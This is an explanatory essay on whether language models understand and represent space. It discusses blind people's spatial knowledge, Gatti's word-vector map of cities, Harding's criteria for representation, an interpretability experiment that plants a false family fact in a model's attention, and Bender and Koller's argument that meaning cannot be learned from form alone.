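Blind people have other sources of spatial knowledge. Landau, Gleitman and Spelke reported in 1981 that a child of two and a half, blind from birth, could find her way directly between two objects after walking only between each of them and a third. This requires combining the lengths of the familiar paths with the angle between them. She can't have used a remembered view of the room, so spatial knowledge doesn't depend on sight. But she had walked the paths, so the study doesn't show that a description would have been enough.

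Blind people's knowledge of colour suggests that language can convey much of the structure of something a learner has never perceived. Blind people can also learn about space without vision, but they do so partly through touch and movement, which a text-trained model lacks, so their spatial knowledge doesn't show that language alone is enough.

Size falls between the two. Another study in the same paper found that blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. People rarely touch bears, and they may have little reason to compare them with cows in conversation.

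### Do people's maps err like maps from text?

If text shapes people's mental maps, their mistakes should resemble those of a map computed from text. Gatti built such a map from static word vectors. A city's "linguistic latitude" is

cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two word vectors. A city whose name occurs in contexts more like those of "North" than those of "South" gets a positive value. Longitude works the same way with "East" and "West". For 25 European capitals in eight languages, real latitude explained 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and real longitude explained 10% of the variation in linguistic longitude. The text map is thus recognisable but badly distorted.

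In the next experiment, 43 Italian students saw the names of two Italian cities and chose the one farther north as quickly as they could. In another, 41 students saw a dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities was there. The study then tested whether real distances or distances on the text map better predicted how often the students were right and how long their correct answers took. The figures below show the share of variation that each kind of distance explained. The last column is based on a standard score for comparing statistical models. A model can fit better by this score even if it explains less of the variation.

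| Task | Measure | Real distances | Text distances | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is farther north? | accuracy | 0.29 | 0.23 | real |
| Which city is farther north? | response time | 0.05 | 0.07 | text |
| Which city is at the dot? | accuracy | 0.03 | 0.02 | real |
| Which city is at the dot? | response time | 0.02 | 0.01 | text |

The results of Gatti's study don't fully support its abstract's claim that linguistic information accounts for "the specific distortions" in people's judgements. Text distances predicted the students' speed slightly better, while real distances predicted which pairs they got right. The students also never placed a city on a map, a limitation the study acknowledges.

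Another weakness of the analysis is that it used the size of the difference between two cities but not its direction. Suppose the text map gives one city a latitude of 0.03 and another 0.01, although the second is farther north. Someone who relied on the text map would choose the wrong city. But the analysis uses only the difference of 0.02, so it predicts a relatively fast and accurate answer. A direct test would use pairs that the text map puts in the wrong order and check whether people make the same mistake.

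A positive result would still have more than one explanation. People read and talk about cities, so they could pick up the same associations as a language model and make mistakes for the same reason. The result would then be evidence of shared information, but people's brains could store and use that information very differently from the model.

### Two arguments that fail

Some human cases count against the argument that models can't understand space because they have no pictures inside. The argument assumes that thought is impossible without mental images. As *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* recounts, Aristotle held this view, and sighted people often find it intuitive. The blind child's route is a counterexample, at least if the images have to be visual. People with aphantasia are also evidence against it, because they solve rotation problems without reporting any images.

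A defender could reply that the child had built another kind of spatial image from touch and movement. The argument then rests on a weaker premise, that spatial understanding requires a layout-like code. This is more plausible, but it no longer rules out language models, because a set of coordinates that later layers use would be such a code. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has one.

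Even if people solve a task by imagining, it doesn't follow that a model that solves the same task also imagines, since the answer "umbrella" can come from a picture or from a list of parts. Millière and Buckner describe the general problem as one of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people solve it. If a model solves it in another way, the score no longer measures the same ability.

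The premise about people is also less secure than it seems. Researchers have often found activity in sensory areas of the brain when people think about colours or movements. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities, namely that such activity is necessary for the knowledge, that it contributes without being necessary, or that it does not contribute at all. Solving the task would guarantee that a person had used this sensory activity only if the activity were necessary.

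Millière and Buckner add that failures should be interpreted as cautiously as successes. Psychologists don't usually conclude that someone lacks an ability because she made a mistake when tired or distracted. Similarly, a model that fails to find a shortcut might have a usable map but misread the grid of characters. But this explanation needs its own evidence, or it could excuse any failure.

### When a structure counts as a representation

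Neither argument addresses what a model represents or how it uses the representation. The simplest standard philosophers have proposed is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that, on this view, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world, and that successful probes of the Othello model are evidence that this model does. But this standard doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong, as a map can be wrong about a street.

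On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's stricter 2018 account, a state must correlate with the thing it represents or correspond to it in structure, and that relation must help explain how the system performs a task it has evolved or learned to do. Suppose that place cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another, so that links among the cells match the layout of a room. The rat's brain exploits this correspondence if it plans a route by following the links, but even an exact match explains nothing about the rat's performance if nothing in the brain depends on them.

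Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns such ideas into three criteria for language models. A pattern of hidden states represents a property, such as whether a town is in the north or south of a country, if:

- information: the states carry information about the property
- use: the model uses this information to perform a task
- misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong

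A probe that succeeds on new examples satisfies the information criterion. To test for use, Harding needs a measure of how much information a single state carries. Let h be the hidden state and g a probe that gives a probability for each possible value of the property. The measure is −H(g(h)), where H is entropy, the uncertainty in those probabilities. If the probe gives 0.9 for "north" and 0.1 for "south", the entropy is

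−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

If both probabilities are 0.5, it rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two options. An edit a removes information from the state if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

The model uses the information if such an edit makes its answers worse and leaves everything else in the state unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the state, so the inequality has to hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Harding suggests considering only simple probes, such as linear ones.

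Changing one property of a hidden state without affecting the others is difficult because a single state carries many properties. To choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", a model must represent that "man" is singular and "children" is plural, and also which of them is the subject. An edit meant to remove information about number may also damage information about the subject, and the answer would get worse whether or not it did.

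The measure reflects how certain the probe is, not whether it is right, so it allows for a state that misrepresents the input. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. In this example, later layers process the state normally, but the state has the wrong content. If states couldn't be wrong in this way, representations could explain a model's successes but not its failures.

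Philosophers disagree about parts of this list. Yetman objects to tying representation to a single task, because that makes claims about what a model represents much less general. He also leaves out misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) leaves it out too, treating it as redundant for beliefs, and adds two requirements, coherence and uniformity.

### A planted false memory

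An experiment by Qin and colleagues shows how Harding's criteria work in practice. They gave a model the statement that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and investigated what in the model represents the fact that Beth's mother is called Alice. They looked in the keys and values that attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier tokens.

One proposal is that the model represents names separately from roles such as "the mother in this story". To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", it would use the name "Beth" to find her role, then find the mother's role, and use that role to retrieve her name. If so, some keys should contain names and have roles in their matching values, while other keys should contain roles and have names in their values.

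Harding would test the information criterion by training a probe, but the team's evidence comes from interventions. They replaced most of the keys and values with averages over many prompts with different names, which removed the names but kept the roles. The model still answered correctly when only a small fraction of the keys and values retained any names. Those few must have carried the mother's name, because the question didn't include it.

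To test for use, the team compared two ways of removing half the names. The model still performed well when names remained only in the keys of the first half of the memory and the values of the second half, but it failed with the reverse arrangement. The proposed order of steps predicts this result. General damage would not easily explain it, since both versions removed a similar amount.

To test for misrepresentation, they replaced the values that link the mother's role to the name "Alice" with values for "Daisy" from another prompt. The model then answered that Beth's mother was Daisy, but when asked about Alice's daughter, it still answered Beth. The edit led the model to treat the text as if it had named Daisy as the mother, which is an error about one specific fact.

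The researchers planted this error, which is enough to meet Harding's "in principle" condition. A stronger test would take questions the model gets wrong on its own and check whether the same values contain the wrong name and whether correcting those values corrects the answer.

The two answers also suggest that the model doesn't read them from a single chart like a genealogist's. Writing "Daisy" over "Alice" on such a chart would change the answers to both questions.

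By these standards, the evidence for maps of real places is less complete. Probes can read a city's coordinates from GPT-Neo, and when Chen and colleagues edited those coordinates, the model's answers about countries changed. But they leave open how the same edits would affect tasks that don't involve geography, and Harding's condition is that everything else should stay the same.

### From representation to understanding

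On some views, a model could meet all of Harding's criteria and still understand nothing. Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. By form they mean the text itself, and by meaning the relation between the text and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends. In their best-known example, an octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them from patterns in their messages. When the other writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words with things.

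This differs from the view that models merely tally which words follow which. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls that view deflationary and argues that findings about models' internal mechanisms make it untenable. The Othello model's record of the board is an example, since tallying moves wouldn't produce a record of each square that researchers can edit. But the finding doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because a model could build a detailed internal map and still have nothing to connect it to the places it represents.

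The formula for Gatti's text map takes north from the word "North", which fixes the map's orientation only relative to another word. Bender and Koller would ask what connects that word to the actual direction, and this is where the disagreement lies.

Harding describes several replies. One is that a state gets its content from its role within the system, so a "north" direction means north if the model uses it as people use the concept. Another is that reference also requires a causal connection to the world, and a third is that later training gives models tasks that involve the world. Many current models also train on images, so "form alone" no longer describes them well. Harding sets the dispute aside because, even if models can represent the world, researchers still have to find out which of its features the models represent.

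Millière and Buckner argue that test scores and descriptions of the training are not enough to establish what a model is capable of. "It only predicts the next token" describes the task but not how the model performs it. Drawing conclusions about a model's capabilities from such a description commits what they call the Re-description Fallacy. They recommend intervening on the mechanism instead. If changing one part while holding everything else fixed changes another part, the first is a direct cause of the second. The same standard applies to claims that a model understands space and to claims that it can't.

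Recent work grades understanding by the mechanisms behind it instead of asking whether a model understands at all. *Mechanistic Indicators* starts from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguishes three levels:

- Conceptual understanding links different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
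- State-of-the-world understanding links such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them.

The bridge feature shows only modest spatial understanding, since a model can recognise the bridge under many descriptions without representing where it is. The Othello model reaches the next level, though only for its board, because it updates its representation of each square as discs change colour, and editing that representation changes the model's moves. A model would have principled understanding if it used a rule for combining steps. The transformer that learned to close loops on random walks may have such a rule, because it also succeeded on grids larger than any in its training, but researchers haven't yet isolated it.

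*Mechanistic Indicators* stresses that shallow shortcuts persist alongside more sophisticated mechanisms in the same model, and describes this as a real difference from human cognition. A language model might reliably track a cup through a story but guess the answer to a question about turning round. Saying that this model understands space would be too broad. Experiments can test the narrower claim that it tracks which object is in which container and uses this to answer questions about the story.

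### Conscious imagery is a separate matter

None of these standards involves conscious experience. A probe measures what information a hidden state carries, and an intervention measures how that state affects the model's behavior. A model could pass every test of spatial understanding without having any conscious images, or have a picture-like code that it never experiences.

Even with people, researchers can't tell from accuracy at mental rotation who has conscious images. They rely instead on what people say about their own experience, sometimes together with brain scans. A model's reports aren't comparable evidence, because it has learned from text written by people who do picture things, and could write "I can see the room in my mind" whether or not it has any experience of the room.
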